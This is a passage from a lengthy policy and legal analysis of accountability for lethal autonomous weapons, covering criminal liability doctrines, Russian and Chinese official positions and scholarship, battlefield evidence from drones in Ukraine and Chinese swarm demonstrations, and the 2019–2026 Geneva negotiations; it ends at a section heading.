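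Individual criminal liability is harder to establish. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, a person must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who believes that one munition in a thousand may pick the wrong vehicle does not know that a particular one will. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That lower standard would close much of the gap in liability, though not for a commander who had no reason to see the risk.

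Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes they failed to stop, even if they did not want them to happen. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their command. Under Article 86, superiors are liable if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures against it.

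Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* argues that a munition cannot be treated as a subordinate under the doctrine of superior responsibility, because the doctrine presupposes a relationship between people, and control over a weapon is a different kind of control. A munition also cannot commit a crime, so there is no crime for the superior to have prevented. The doctrine still covers a general who knows that a unit keeps launching munitions over crowded roads and does nothing about it.

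### Russia's rule and a fault that nobody could foresee

In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia places responsibility for the use of LAWS on "the official who assigns a mission for them and orders their use". That official should understand how the system works and decides whether and how to use it. Russia also holds states and individuals, including developers and manufacturers, responsible under international law for their decisions to develop and use the technology. According to Gerald Mako's analysis for the Lieber Institute, Russia considers existing rules sufficient, including command responsibility under Articles 86 and 87, and Russian criminal law adds penalties for breaches.

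One advantage of the rule is that an official who ordered a strike cannot blame the algorithm, and a junior operator who only watched a screen does not become the scapegoat. Another is that it requires officials to understand the weapons they use, so an official is at fault simply for ordering a strike with a weapon he does not understand.

Now suppose that the munition hit the ambulance because a memory chip failed in flight and corrupted the target profile. The manufacturer had tested the batch properly, and nobody had seen the fault before. Russia's rule still makes the official and everyone else on its list responsible, but nobody is liable. The official would not be convicted, because under Article 28 of Russia's Criminal Code a person causes harm innocently if he did not foresee it and could not have foreseen it. The engineers have the same defence. Command responsibility does not apply,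 since no subordinate did anything wrong and no information pointed to the fault. The Russian state could pay compensation, but it could also argue that it aimed the attack at armour, took every feasible precaution and violated no law.

The legal result changes if someone had warning of the danger. Thomas Weigend, a German criminal lawyer, gives the example of a commander who uses a system in combat after learning during tests that it strays from its course. That commander could foresee a specific danger, and a court could convict if it accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt.

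Russia could reply that courts should not punish people for harm they could not have foreseen, whether a robot or a conventional shell caused it. This is a sound principle of criminal law, but it does not show that autonomy makes no difference, because a weapon that chooses its own targets can surprise its user in more ways than a shell can. Russia's methods of control would make some of those surprises less likely, but Russia does not require any of these methods.

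Russia includes developers and manufacturers among those responsible but would leave enforcement against them to individual states. In its June 2026 position paper, it called it "counterproductive" for international bodies to help states make private companies comply with international law, and said states should regulate the private sector at their own discretion. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, and Russian criminal law does not recognise corporate guilt either. A Russian arms company would therefore face at most a civil claim or an administrative penalty, in the courts of the state that buys its weapons.

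### Russian lawyers who see a gap

Several Russian lawyers disagree with their government about whether existing law is enough. One of them, E. A. Glukhov, a military lawyer with the rank of colonel of justice, wrote in the General Staff's journal, *Voennaya Mysl*, in August 2022 that technology had again overtaken the law. He found no special Russian rules on the military use of AI, and no rule in Russian or international law that requires a person to take part when a robot kills. CNA's *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022) includes the article in English.

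Glukhov argues that nobody can break rules that do not exist, and that Russia's constitution forbids punishing an act that was not an offence at the time. His argument goes too far as a general claim, since deliberately killing civilians is a crime in Russia whatever the weapon. It is more convincing for negligence, because a court cannot decide whether an officer was careless with an autonomous weapon without some standard of careful use, and Glukhov could not find one.

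Two of Glukhov's cases are difficult for the official Russian position. One is a technical failure not caused by anything the operator did, as with the memory chip, and the other is a program that rewrites itself. Glukhov reasons that the developer cannot be responsible for software that has changed since delivery, and that the user cannot fully control a system whose rules of behaviour he does not know. In the second case, this reasoning removes both the developer and the official from Russia's list of those who can be held responsible.

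Glukhov's remedy is a detailed set of national rules. They would:

- list the decisions that only a person may take and the weapons that may not have AI at all;
- say when a system may act without waiting for approval, for instance against an incoming missile;
- require it to stop for a white flag, raised hands or a wounded soldier;
- divide liability between the state, the military command and the manufacturer;
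- set out when an operator may reject the software's advice without legal consequences.

The last item addresses a pressure on operators that the official rule does not cover. An officer who overrides the software and is wrong is easier to blame than one who follows it, so a nervous operator's safest course is to follow the software. Glukhov compares an operator in that position to Pavlov's dog with a weapon. Russia's unpublished 2022 Concept on AI weapons may already contain some of these rules.

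A. P. Evseev, who teaches international law at the Russian State University of Justice, goes further in *"Beautiful future"? Artificial intelligence and international crimes* (2025). He describes a "lacuna of impunity" and tries several ways to close it.

Evseev first considers making the robot a legal person, an idea that a committee of the European Parliament floated in 2017 for the most advanced machines. He rejects it, largely following V. D. Zorkin, the head of Russia's Constitutional Court, because an AI system has no guilty mind and no property from which to compensate anyone. He also rejects treating the weapon like a company, because courts punish companies for training staff badly or tolerating misconduct, whereas an unlawful strike by an autonomous weapon is more likely to result from a technical fault.

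Another theory treats the programmer or user as committing the crime through the machine, much as a gang leader commits one through a subordinate. Evseev points out that this again treats the robot as a "person". Article 30 of the Rome Statute would cover a manufacturer or operator who went ahead knowing that a defect was bound to cause harm, but Evseev expects such cases to be extremely rare. Command responsibility under the same statute covers "forces", and Evseev reports Weigend's view that machines are not forces.

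Evseev concludes by dividing responsibility between the manufacturer, which would answer for technical defects, and the operator or another responsible person, who would answer for unlawful use on the battlefield if that person had some degree of "meaningful human control". Russian diplomats reject that phrase as having no relation to law. Evseev argues that it does matter legally, because without such control courts have nobody to convict and commanders can blame the machine.

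### Designers, companies and a draft treaty

Russian lawyers disagree about whether designers are responsible. Zorkin says that a system's error is its creator's error, which implies that the people who wrote the software are responsible. Glukhov would not hold them responsible once the program has changed itself. Evseev wants manufacturers to be liable for defects but, citing an article by E. N. Melnikova, sees a practical problem in that several companies in several countries may have written parts of the same software, so each can blame the others. Melnikova proposes that, for AI in general, whoever controls the system should be responsible for the harm it causes. This is close to Russia's rule about the official's responsibility, although Melnikova offers it to close a gap in responsibility that Russian diplomats do not acknowledge.

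The most radical Russian proposal is a complete draft treaty. Begishev (2026) titled it *United Nations Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Use*, but it is his own text, not a UN document. It would ban weapons that select and hit targets without meaningful human control, give states eight months to destroy or modify those they have, and create an organisation with the power to inspect. Article 11 would make people and companies criminally liable for breaking the prohibitions, so Russia would have to introduce corporate guilt into its criminal law.

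Begishev would make it a crime to knowingly build or launch a prohibited weapon. This avoids the problem of the commander's state of mind, because a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone foresaw the death of the ambulance crew. The offence would cover a commander who launches a weapon that nobody can stop, but not the malfunction of a permitted weapon. It also depends on a treaty that Begishev's government has refused to negotiate.

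The PIR Center, a Russian arms control think tank, has published views on both sides. Its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024) closely follows the official line that whoever assigns the task and gives the order is responsible, that engineers and manufacturers are accountable throughout the weapon's life, and that the law needs no changes.

A later chapter, PIR Center's *Hacking the Future*, is more critical. It discusses Lavender and Gospel, Israeli programs that recommended targets in Gaza, and concludes that the people who set the algorithms' parameters are responsible for violations, not the algorithms. But it also finds "gray zones" of responsibility between developers, operators and commanders, and suggests an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit AI. It reports Russia's view that existing law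 is sufficient and does not criticize it. A Russian author may find it easier to point out gaps in the law when discussing Israeli programs.

Evseev is the most direct about Russian policy. He writes that Russia may take whatever position it likes, as long as it does not encourage impunity by blocking every attempt at international control over the development of these weapons. His article appeared in 2025 in a journal of the Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow. Lawyers in Russia have little to gain from criticizing the official position in wartime, so such criticism is good evidence that not all of them accept it.

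### China's "final subject of responsibility"

China's official answer is shorter than Russia's. In its 2025 submission to the UN, China says a human is always "the final subject of responsibility". This formula rules out blaming the machine, but it does not specify whether that human is the commander, the operator, the programmer or the minister who bought the weapon, or what that person must have known. In 2016, China told the parties to the convention that holding anyone accountable for these weapons would be difficult, and cited this as a reason for new law. The 2025 formula does not address that difficulty.

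The PLA's way of making decisions makes it even harder to assign responsibility. Russia's rule assumes that one official gives the order, but in PLA units a Party committee makes major decisions collectively, and the commander and political commissar share responsibility for carrying them out. A commander can presumably act alone in urgent combat. But if a committee approved the use of a swarm over a city, the final subject of responsibility could be a dozen people, none of whom chose the target.

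China's 2022 test for an acceptable weapon requires that people be able to suspend it at any time, so the obvious person to blame is whoever could have suspended it and did not. This suggests only a partial answer, because no one could have suspended the jammed munitions. Mako similarly argues in his Lieber Institute article on China that because China would ban so few weapons, many highly autonomous ones would remain lawful, and accountability for those is much harder to establish. Chinese criminal law would not solve this problem. Under Article 16 of the Criminal Law, as under Article 28 in Russia, harm from causes a person could not foresee is not a crime, and the wartime offence in Article 446 covers cruelty to innocent residents, not malfunctions.

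Chinese military writers usually hold the commander responsible, but some treat the question as more open than the diplomats do. Cai and colleagues asked in 2019 who would answer for a mistaken strike. In 2024 Liu Kui called for clear rules on accountability, which implies that the existing ones are not clear enough. Glukhov's complaint is similar, though Liu was writing about AI models in general, not about a legal gap for autonomous weapons.

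These writers hold commanders and users mainly responsible. They are officers and military researchers, not international lawyers, so their views are weak evidence of what Chinese legal scholars think about designers' liability or the need for a treaty. Chinese lawyers may well disagree with each other as much as Russian lawyers do.

### Whether soldiers leave the same gap

Western lawyers who see a gap disagree about how to close it. Human Rights Watch calls the obstacles to holding anyone accountable insurmountable and wants a ban. Weigend would instead add a rule to the Rome Statute making commanders liable for harm an autonomous weapon causes if they could have foreseen that it was about to seriously harm protected people or objects. Evseev doubts that many commanders would be liable under such a rule, because they often have no technical training and even the developers cannot always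 predict what the system will do. Halajová examines four existing forms of criminal liability to see whether the present rules are enough.

Other Western lawyers think critics exaggerate the problem. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, argued in 2013 that a human is still responsible when a weapon acts alone, since people decide how to program it and when to use it. Russia makes almost the same argument. Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics compare the machine with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly, and that no such soldier exists.

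An air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2009 supports Heller's side, because people made every decision and nobody went to prison. A German colonel ordered the strike on fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized, and it killed 91 civilians, according to Evseev's discussion of the case. The colonel had checked with an informant at least seven times, through a subordinate, that no civilians were nearby. German prosecutors closed the case because they found that he had believed only insurgents were present, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted their investigation as adequate.

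In the Kunduz case, prosecutors could at least ask the colonel what he knew and why he believed it. If a munition mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, investigators can question the commander about the launch, but for the choice of target they have only the weapon's logs, if any survive the explosion. Bo, in a reply to Heller in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, challenges the comparison between human and machine mistakes on other grounds. She disputes both the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people and the idea that mistakes in war must always leave accountability gaps. If she is right, the Kunduz case is a reason to improve the law on human mistakes as well, and does not justify accepting the same result from machines.

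Some writers focus on compensation, which would help the families in the case of the memory chip, as no theory of criminal guilt does. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 that states should pay for the serious harm their autonomous weapons cause without anyone having to prove that an individual committed a crime. Glukhov, a Russian colonel, suggested that Russia might have to adapt its rules on compulsory liability insurance. He noted that a 2021 amendment classes weapons as a "source of increased danger", for which Russian civil law normally makes the owner pay regardless of fault, but acknowledged that the amended law covers few military weapons.

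### The Martens Clause

Lawyers also disagree about whether the law already forbids handing such decisions to a machine. Under the Martens Clause, as worded in Additional Protocol I, people in cases no treaty covers remain protected by principles derived from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Supporters of a ban use the clause to test the weapon itself. They argue that if letting a machine choose whom to kill offends the public conscience, the weapon is unlawful or soon should be.

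The PIR Center gives the fullest version of Russia's reply. It argues that the clause applies only to human conduct, including decisions about programming and using a weapon, because nobody can demand humanity from a machine. It adds that states should restrict a type of weapon only on clear evidence that its use can never comply with the core principles of IHL.

The first point is true but does not settle the dispute. Supporters of a ban ask whether a *person* may program a weapon to choose human targets and then launch it, and on the PIR Center's own reading the clause covers both decisions. The second point does not match what states have done. A soldier can aim a blinding laser precisely at an enemy combatant, yet states banned such lasers in 1995, and Russia joined the ban.

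Russia once went further. In the mid-1990s, in the International Court of Justice's case on nuclear weapons, it suggested that the clause might formally no longer apply, because the Geneva Conventions and their protocols had supplied the complete code that the clause was meant to stand in for. The court replied in 1996 that the clause undoubtedly still existed, and called it an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the court did not find that the clause made nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances, which supports Russia's narrower claim that the clause cannot ban a weapon by itself. Mako now lists the clause among the rules that Russia says are sufficient.

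Both Russian scholars who want international controls invoke the Martens Clause. Begishev puts it in the preamble of the draft treaty, where it gives states a reason to agree on a ban but does not impose one. Evseev wants it to govern autonomous weapons until states agree on something better. That use is modest and hard for Russia to object to, but a court could not convict anybody under the clause, because a conviction requires a defined crime and "the dictates of public conscience" do not define one.

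### Disputes between governments and disputes between lawyers

The national disagreements are mostly about who may make and apply the rules. Russia rejects international standards for its officials and arms companies. The United States shares Russia's view that existing law is largely sufficient, while China has said since 2016 that the law needs a supplement but has attached conditions to one. A scholar's nationality is a poor guide to their position. On human control, Evseev and Begishev are closer to Human Rights Watch than to the Russian Foreign Ministry, and Schmitt is closer to the ministry than they are.

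Lawyers within each country disagree about the questions of criminal law, for reasons that have little to do with foreign policy. They dispute whether recklessness should be enough for a war crime, whether a commander's duty to supervise soldiers can extend to software, and how long a designer should be held responsible for a program that keeps changing. Evseev takes much of his argument from Weigend, and Glukhov is troubled by self-modifying programs, the case for which Matthias originally described the responsibility gap.

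Agreement among lawyers would have limited effect while governments control enforcement. Russia, China and the United States do not belong to the International Criminal Court, so a new rule on commanders in the Rome Statute would not bind them as members. Their officers could still face the court for crimes committed on the territory of a member state, such as Ukraine, which joined in January 2025. In their own countries' courts, the prosecutor, the defendant and the buyer of the weapon would all work for the same state.

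## Whether weapons and conduct match the stated positions

Russia and Ukraine both use drones with autonomous functions in combat, so outsiders can compare Russia's statements in Geneva with many examples of what it does in war. China has shown comparable weapons only in tests, exercises and advertising. Whether either country's weapons match its statements depends on what the software does. Journalists use "AI drone" for aircraft that navigate by themselves, home in on a target a person has chosen, or choose the target themselves. Only the last kind is an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's definition.

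### What Russian drones do by themselves

The Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, a long-range drone that dives into its target. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, has warned that the Geran can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. This makes the drone less dependent on the satellite signals that Ukraine jams, but it does not let the drone choose its own target. The Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research group, points out in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Russia's autonomous long-range weapons) that American Tomahawk missiles already matched images of terrain in the 1980s.

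The Geran has machine vision for terminal guidance, which takes over in the last part of the flight. *Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (Euromaidan Press, July 2026) reported that Russia had added machine vision to the Gerbera, a drone that costs about $10,000. The Lancet, Russia's best-known loitering munition, still needed a pilot in March 2026, when Ukraine's military intelligence directorate said Russia was only "trying to introduce elements of autonomous guidance" (Euromaidan Press, *GUR*).

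In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that Russian and Ukrainian machine-vision drones could store the image of a target and follow it, but could not tell targets apart without a person. Ukrainian intelligence, however, claims that the V2U, a Russian drone that operates mainly in the Sumy region, can identify and attack targets without human intervention, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine's Sumy Oblast*.

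In the best-documented case, on 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. An experimental AI system guided it entirely, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that operators had directed the aircraft towards a specific place. The software therefore chose the target if that place was a district, but the operators had mostly chosen it themselves if the place was one small site.

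The physical evidence is good but incomplete. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and unencrypted object-recognition code in the drone's wreckage. The computer proves little, because the same module can run navigation or tracking software. The code is more informative, because it shows what the drone could recognise. But neither shows which object the software picked in the last seconds, or whether an operator could still have stopped the drone.

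Several outlets carried the story, but they mostly repeated the *New York Times*, whose sources included Ukrainian military officials with an interest in the conclusion. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) says only that the strike "may be the first case" of its kind for Russia. Russia has therefore probably used at least one weapon that chose its own target.

There is less evidence that it does so routinely. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026), published three days before the strike, described large numbers of AI-enabled Molniyas but does not establish that each one selected targets. At the Geneva conference that November, activists said that armed drones had struck independently in a few cases but that no army had fielded such drones widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*,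 2026).

### Whether these weapons contradict Russia's position

A Molniya drone that picks its own target would not violate Russia's stated policy on control. Russia lets each state choose its methods of control, and sending a drone to a particular place is a limit on area, one of the eight methods. Russia could also say that the drone is ordnance and so not a LAWS. Its position permits so much that it is hard to contradict. But the strike weakens Russia's older argument that discussion is premature because no working examples exist, at least for anyone who doesn't share Russia's definition of LAWS.

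Russia's claim to review its weapons throughout development and service is easier to test. *From Shahed to Geran* (Bondar and Errera, 2026), a study for the think tank CSIS, describes how the Geran drone has developed since 2022. Competing factories modify the drone, units try out improvised changes in combat, and manufacturers standardise what works, in a cycle that takes weeks.

A legal review could keep up with a new antenna or a larger warhead, but reviewing new recognition software in that time would be much harder because reviewers need to know how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Russia's list of control methods includes testing in a real operating environment. A front line is such an environment, but a failed test there can harm the people on the ground. Thorough reviews are therefore unlikely, though this does not prove that Russia skips its reviews. Russia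 could answer the doubt by publishing a single thorough review.

### Civilian casualties from short-range drones

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, which verifies individual casualties, reported in *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026) that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. In 2024, they killed 226 and injured 1,528, so civilian casualties from these drones rose by 120 percent.

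The monitoring mission's 2025 drone figures cover both sides of the front and do not separate casualties by attacker, but its totals for all weapons allow a rough estimate of Russia's share. Of the 14,656 civilian casualties the mission verified that year, Russian attacks on government-controlled territory caused all but 510. Even if Ukrainian short-range drones caused all 510, Russian forces would be responsible for about 87 percent of the short-range drone casualties. *Deadly Drones* (2025), an earlier bulletin from the mission, gives 89 percent for February 2022 to April 2025.

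In June 2026, short-range drones killed 89 civilians and injured 588, the highest monthly total the UN had recorded, according to ASIS International's *Short Range High Impact Drones*. In October they killed 68 and injured 380, according to the mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

These numbers do not measure how accurate the drones are. Both armies now fly far more of them, and outsiders do not know how many sorties Russia launches, so the rate of civilian casualties per attack could have risen or fallen. The numbers also provide little evidence about autonomy, because the mission defines short-range drones as small remote-controlled aircraft, most of which send live video to an operator. It counts Gerans separately, grouping them with missiles as long-range weapons.

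Gerald Mako's Lieber Institute article on Russia overlooks this difference. He cites the 2025 figures as evidence that "AI-assisted drones" have made civilians less safe, and concludes that Russia's AI-enhanced systems are more likely to erode compliance with the law than to improve it. He may be right, but casualties from piloted drones cannot prove it.

### Deliberate attacks by human pilots

Russia's use of piloted drones does test the value of human control. *They are hunting us* (May 2025), a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, examined attacks in Kherson province, where Russian operators flew drones across the Dnipro river. The commission interviewed 91 people and established where 124 videos posted by Russian Telegram channels were filmed. It concluded that the operators could see their victims clearly and meant to hit civilians, and that Russian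 forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity.

The monitoring mission's bulletin describes attacks made under this control. One operator followed a car until the driver, a 68-year-old man, stopped and got out. The man pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands, and the operator dropped a munition on him. Other operators hit buses through the ventilation windows in their roofs. The mission counted at least 29 attacks on ambulances and emergency crews.

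Human Rights Watch (2025) separately investigated the Kherson strikes and described them as apparently deliberate or reckless. The monitoring mission, slightly more cautious than the commission, found the attacks "consistent with a policy" of targeting anyone in certain areas but could not verify who ran the Telegram channels. Neither UN body is a court, and Russia did not answer the commission's questions.

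These findings undercut any suggestion that Russian practice protects civilians. Russia's argument that autonomy reduces human error also has limits, because the operators in Kherson attacked civilians deliberately, and better recognition software does not protect people from an operator who wants to kill them.

But the same findings are awkward for advocates of human control, because they show that people who control a weapon can still use it unlawfully. The operators had a live picture, chose each target and could abort until the last moment, which is more control than most proposals in Geneva would require. Some of Russia's short-range drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam. Mako observes that this link provides exactly the "timely intervention" Russia recommends, and that Russian forces have used such drones to hunt civilians.

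How an autonomous drone would have treated the man with grey hair depends on the target profile someone wrote for it. A defender of autonomous weapons could argue that a machine would have done better, and a drone that attacks only armoured vehicles would have ignored him. But Telegram posts linked to the Russian units declared parts of Kherson a "red zone" in which any movement was a target, and the mission found that some operators seemed to attack the first moving vehicle they saw. An army that wanted this could program a drone to attack anything that moves, and the drone would do so without the hesitation a human pilot might feel.

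Human pilots also leave better evidence. The commission could infer intent because the videos showed what the operators saw before they struck. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, investigators had at least part of the code, but only because nobody had encrypted it.

Campaigners can fairly reply that they never claimed human control was sufficient, and that they want it in addition to the rules on distinction and proportionality. What happened in Kherson is still a reason to distrust any standard that requires only a person in the loop.

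### Chinese swarms, exercises and sales claims

China has no comparable record of combat. Most of what outsiders know about its swarms comes from state television, manufacturers and procurement notices.

The most detailed demonstration is in *China-Drone Swarm Operations System*, which the state broadcaster CCTV released in March 2026. On a test range, the Atlas system, from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), identified the command vehicle among three similar-looking targets and launched drones that locked on and hit it. An engineer announced the attack as "an autonomous strike". Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, and a single operator can manage up to 96.

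The footage shows that the software can pick a target from a small set under favourable conditions, but not how well it would work amid smoke, decoys or civilian traffic. It also does not show whether the operator had to approve the target between identification and launch, which is the most important fact in the dispute over control. Even if approval is compulsory, one person cannot supervise 96 attacks closely. Looking at each drone's video once, for two seconds, would take more than three minutes.

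Two months earlier, CCTV had shown a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. Software divides tasks among the drones, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026). DroneXL (2026) reported that a researcher at the university said the drones can plan their own paths when an enemy jams them. This ability does not imply that they can choose targets, since a jammed drone could use it to fly home.

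CETC's engineers said on state television that their drones "know how to complete the mission together" even with "zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). If the mission is a strike, this conflicts with China's own requirement that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, because a swarm with no signal cannot receive an order to stop. But engineers promoting a product may exaggerate, and the version the PLA buys may have to turn back when it loses contact.

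The evidence from procurement has similar limits. The institute describes a small company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, that advertises a module with "autonomous target recognition" for attack quadcopters and is probably looking for PLA contracts. The advertisement shows only what the company hopes to sell. American researchers have collected thousands of PLA procurement requests, which are better evidence of what the military wants, but these do not show whether the products were delivered or how units configure the software.

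Exercises reveal little more about control. In a January 2026 exercise, a PLA Navy unit's ships used missiles and interception systems against waves of low-flying attack drones. The exercise shows that the navy expects to face such attacks, but the available account does not identify who decided to fire.

Without evidence from combat or published reviews, outsiders cannot know how often Chinese recognition software makes mistakes, whether PLA rules require approval for each target, or what a swarm does when its link fails. China could disclose how its swarms respond to a lost link without revealing much of military value, since an enemy would learn this at the start of a war. Until it does, outsiders cannot use the PLA's conduct to confirm or refute what China's diplomats say.

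### The same test for Ukraine, the United States and Israel

Ukraine is developing much the same technology as Russia, for the same reasons. Its defence ministry describes drones whose onboard computers take over from manual guidance for the final approach and identify military equipment in live video, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that such software can lock on from up to two kilometres away.

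The Ukrainian Hornet drone has partial AI guidance that lets it "independently select its target", according to George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. If he is right, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon by the same standard as the V2U. The evidence is not conclusive for either drone, because the Hornet's autonomy rests on an analyst's description and the V2U's on an enemy's intelligence report.

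Mako considers Ukraine's use of AI more restrained than Russia's and generally lawful. The UN evidence on piloted drones is less reassuring. Up to April 2025, the monitoring mission attributed 61 deaths and 282 injuries in Russian-occupied territory to short-range drones. Some of the attacks were on buses and ambulances that showed no sign of military use. The mission did not find the pattern of systematic targeting that it found on the Russian side. But Ukraine had not made its drone footage public, so the mission lacked the kind of evidence that had revealed Russian operators' intentions.

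The United States first used the LUCAS drone, its copy of the Shahed, in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. Bondar and Errera describe Shahed-type drones as most effective against fixed targets. A LUCAS that flies to coordinates a person has entered is no more autonomous than a cruise missile, and its use would be compatible with the Pentagon's directive. Outsiders cannot check whether any version can do more on its own, so American practice is nearly as opaque as Chinese practice in this respect, although Congress can demand answers.

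Bondar and Errera also argue that the American military is not organised to adapt as fast as Russia's. Some of that slowness is deliberate, since substantial changes can restart the Pentagon's senior review. An army that updated its software every few weeks would have to either review it constantly or decide that few changes were substantial.

Israel's Harpy loitering munition, which searches for enemy radars and dives on them, fits the Israeli view that people can exercise judgement before launch. The targeting program Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, is harder to reconcile with that view. In 2024 the magazine *+972* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that analysts examine each target independently.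 Lavender is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, but if the officers' account is accurate, a person approved every strike while exercising very little judgement.

### What conduct shows about a legal position

Customary law forms when states follow a practice and believe that the law requires or permits it, so a breach alone does not change a rule. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that a state that breaks a rule but pleads an exception to it confirms the rule. Russia denies that it targets civilians and does not claim a right to do so. The attacks in Kherson are therefore evidence that Russian forces broke the rule of distinction, but not that Russia rejects it.

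Misconduct does not refute a legal argument, so the behaviour of Russia's drone pilots does not determine whether Russia is right that existing law covers autonomous weapons. The United States holds a similar view of the law and would be just as right or wrong as Russia.

A state can sincerely want a joint ban on a weapon while building it in case others refuse, so not every weapons programme is proof of insincerity. The United States and the Soviet Union both deployed intermediate-range missiles before they agreed in 1987 to destroy them. China has proposed an international ban on weapons with five specific traits. If it built a weapon with all five, that would raise doubts about its motives but would not break a promise, because the proposal has never become a treaty.

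Conduct is much better evidence about a government's factual claims than about its legal beliefs. Russia says that autonomy will spare civilians, that its reviews are thorough and that national discretion is a sufficient safeguard. China says that its relevant weapons stay under human control. Wreckage, casualty records and test results can support or weaken each of these claims.

For Russia, the third claim is the most open to challenge, because national discretion requires other states to trust Russia to enforce the law on its own forces. The Commission of Inquiry found that the Kherson attacks followed an organisational policy, and concluded in its October 2025 report to the General Assembly that Russian authorities had coordinated actions to drive civilians from their homes. According to these findings, the chain of command that Russia presents as the safeguard contributed to the attacks.

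This weakens the case for letting each state decide how to maintain control, but it doesn't show that a treaty would work better. A government that ignores the ban on attacking civilians might also ignore a ban on autonomous weapons. New rules would help most where outsiders could detect a breach, for instance by examining the code in a crashed drone, and least where compliance depended on what a commander was thinking at launch.

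## The attempt to agree a common text in Geneva, 2019 to 2026

The 11 Guiding Principles of 2019 made humans responsible for autonomous weapons but did not specify what governments had to do. The Group of Governmental Experts spent the next seven years trying to agree on that. In September 2026 it agreed on a text that defines these weapons and lists measures for controlling them. In November the parties to the convention endorsed the text but would not open treaty negotiations. They gave the group two more years to produce an instrument and left the instrument's legal status undecided.

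### From principles to a rolling text

The group's 2021 mandate, to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", could cover anything from a treaty to guidance on good practice. Some states wanted a treaty straight away, and ten of them, including Argentina, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a route to one in the *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022).

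In 2023 the parties gave the group the more concrete task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An element is a draft paragraph that could later go into a treaty, a political declaration or a manual. Austria could therefore treat the paragraphs as a draft treaty while the United States treated them as voluntary guidance. This got everyone drafting but postponed the main disagreement to the end. The parties had hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, according to the Russian-language United Nations report of their meeting that year (2025). The group needed until September 2026 and 30 days of formal meetings.

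In 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a first draft himself rather than wait for delegations to agree on one. This draft, the rolling text, combined proposals that states had already made, and he kept revising it as they commented. Reaching Critical Will lists one version from November 2024 and partial updates from two consecutive days in March 2025. Until June 2026 the text had five boxes, on the definition, existing law, rules specific to LAWS, measures to reduce risk, and accountability.

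In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to negotiate from, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That November, the United Nations (2025) published a working paper on the group's work from 44 states, which did not include Russia, China or the United States. Algeria endorsed the text on behalf of the African parties in August 2026, and by 4 September Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 supporters.

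### What the drafts lost and gained

The group began its last week on 31 August 2026 with a draft of more than 12 pages. The chair reminded delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours. The group adopted its report on 4 September. The table compares earlier drafts with that report, relying on a summary of United Nations documents by the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun and on delegations' later descriptions.

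| Clause | Earlier draft | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role in the definition | Includes weapons with "only nominal human input after activation" (July 2024) | Weapons that act without intervention by a human operator |
| Exclusion from the definition | Personnel determine the specific target (July 2026) | Personnel determine the specific target and the timing |
| Unpredictable weapons | Use prohibited (December 2025) | No separate prohibition |
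| Targets | "Military objects" only (December 2025) | Types of target suitably limited |
| Learning in use | No significant change to mission parameters, "including through real-time machine learning" (December 2025) | No such limit |
| Stopping the weapon | "Deactivated in a timely manner" and/or self-destruct (December 2025) | Deactivation as far as feasible |

#### Definition

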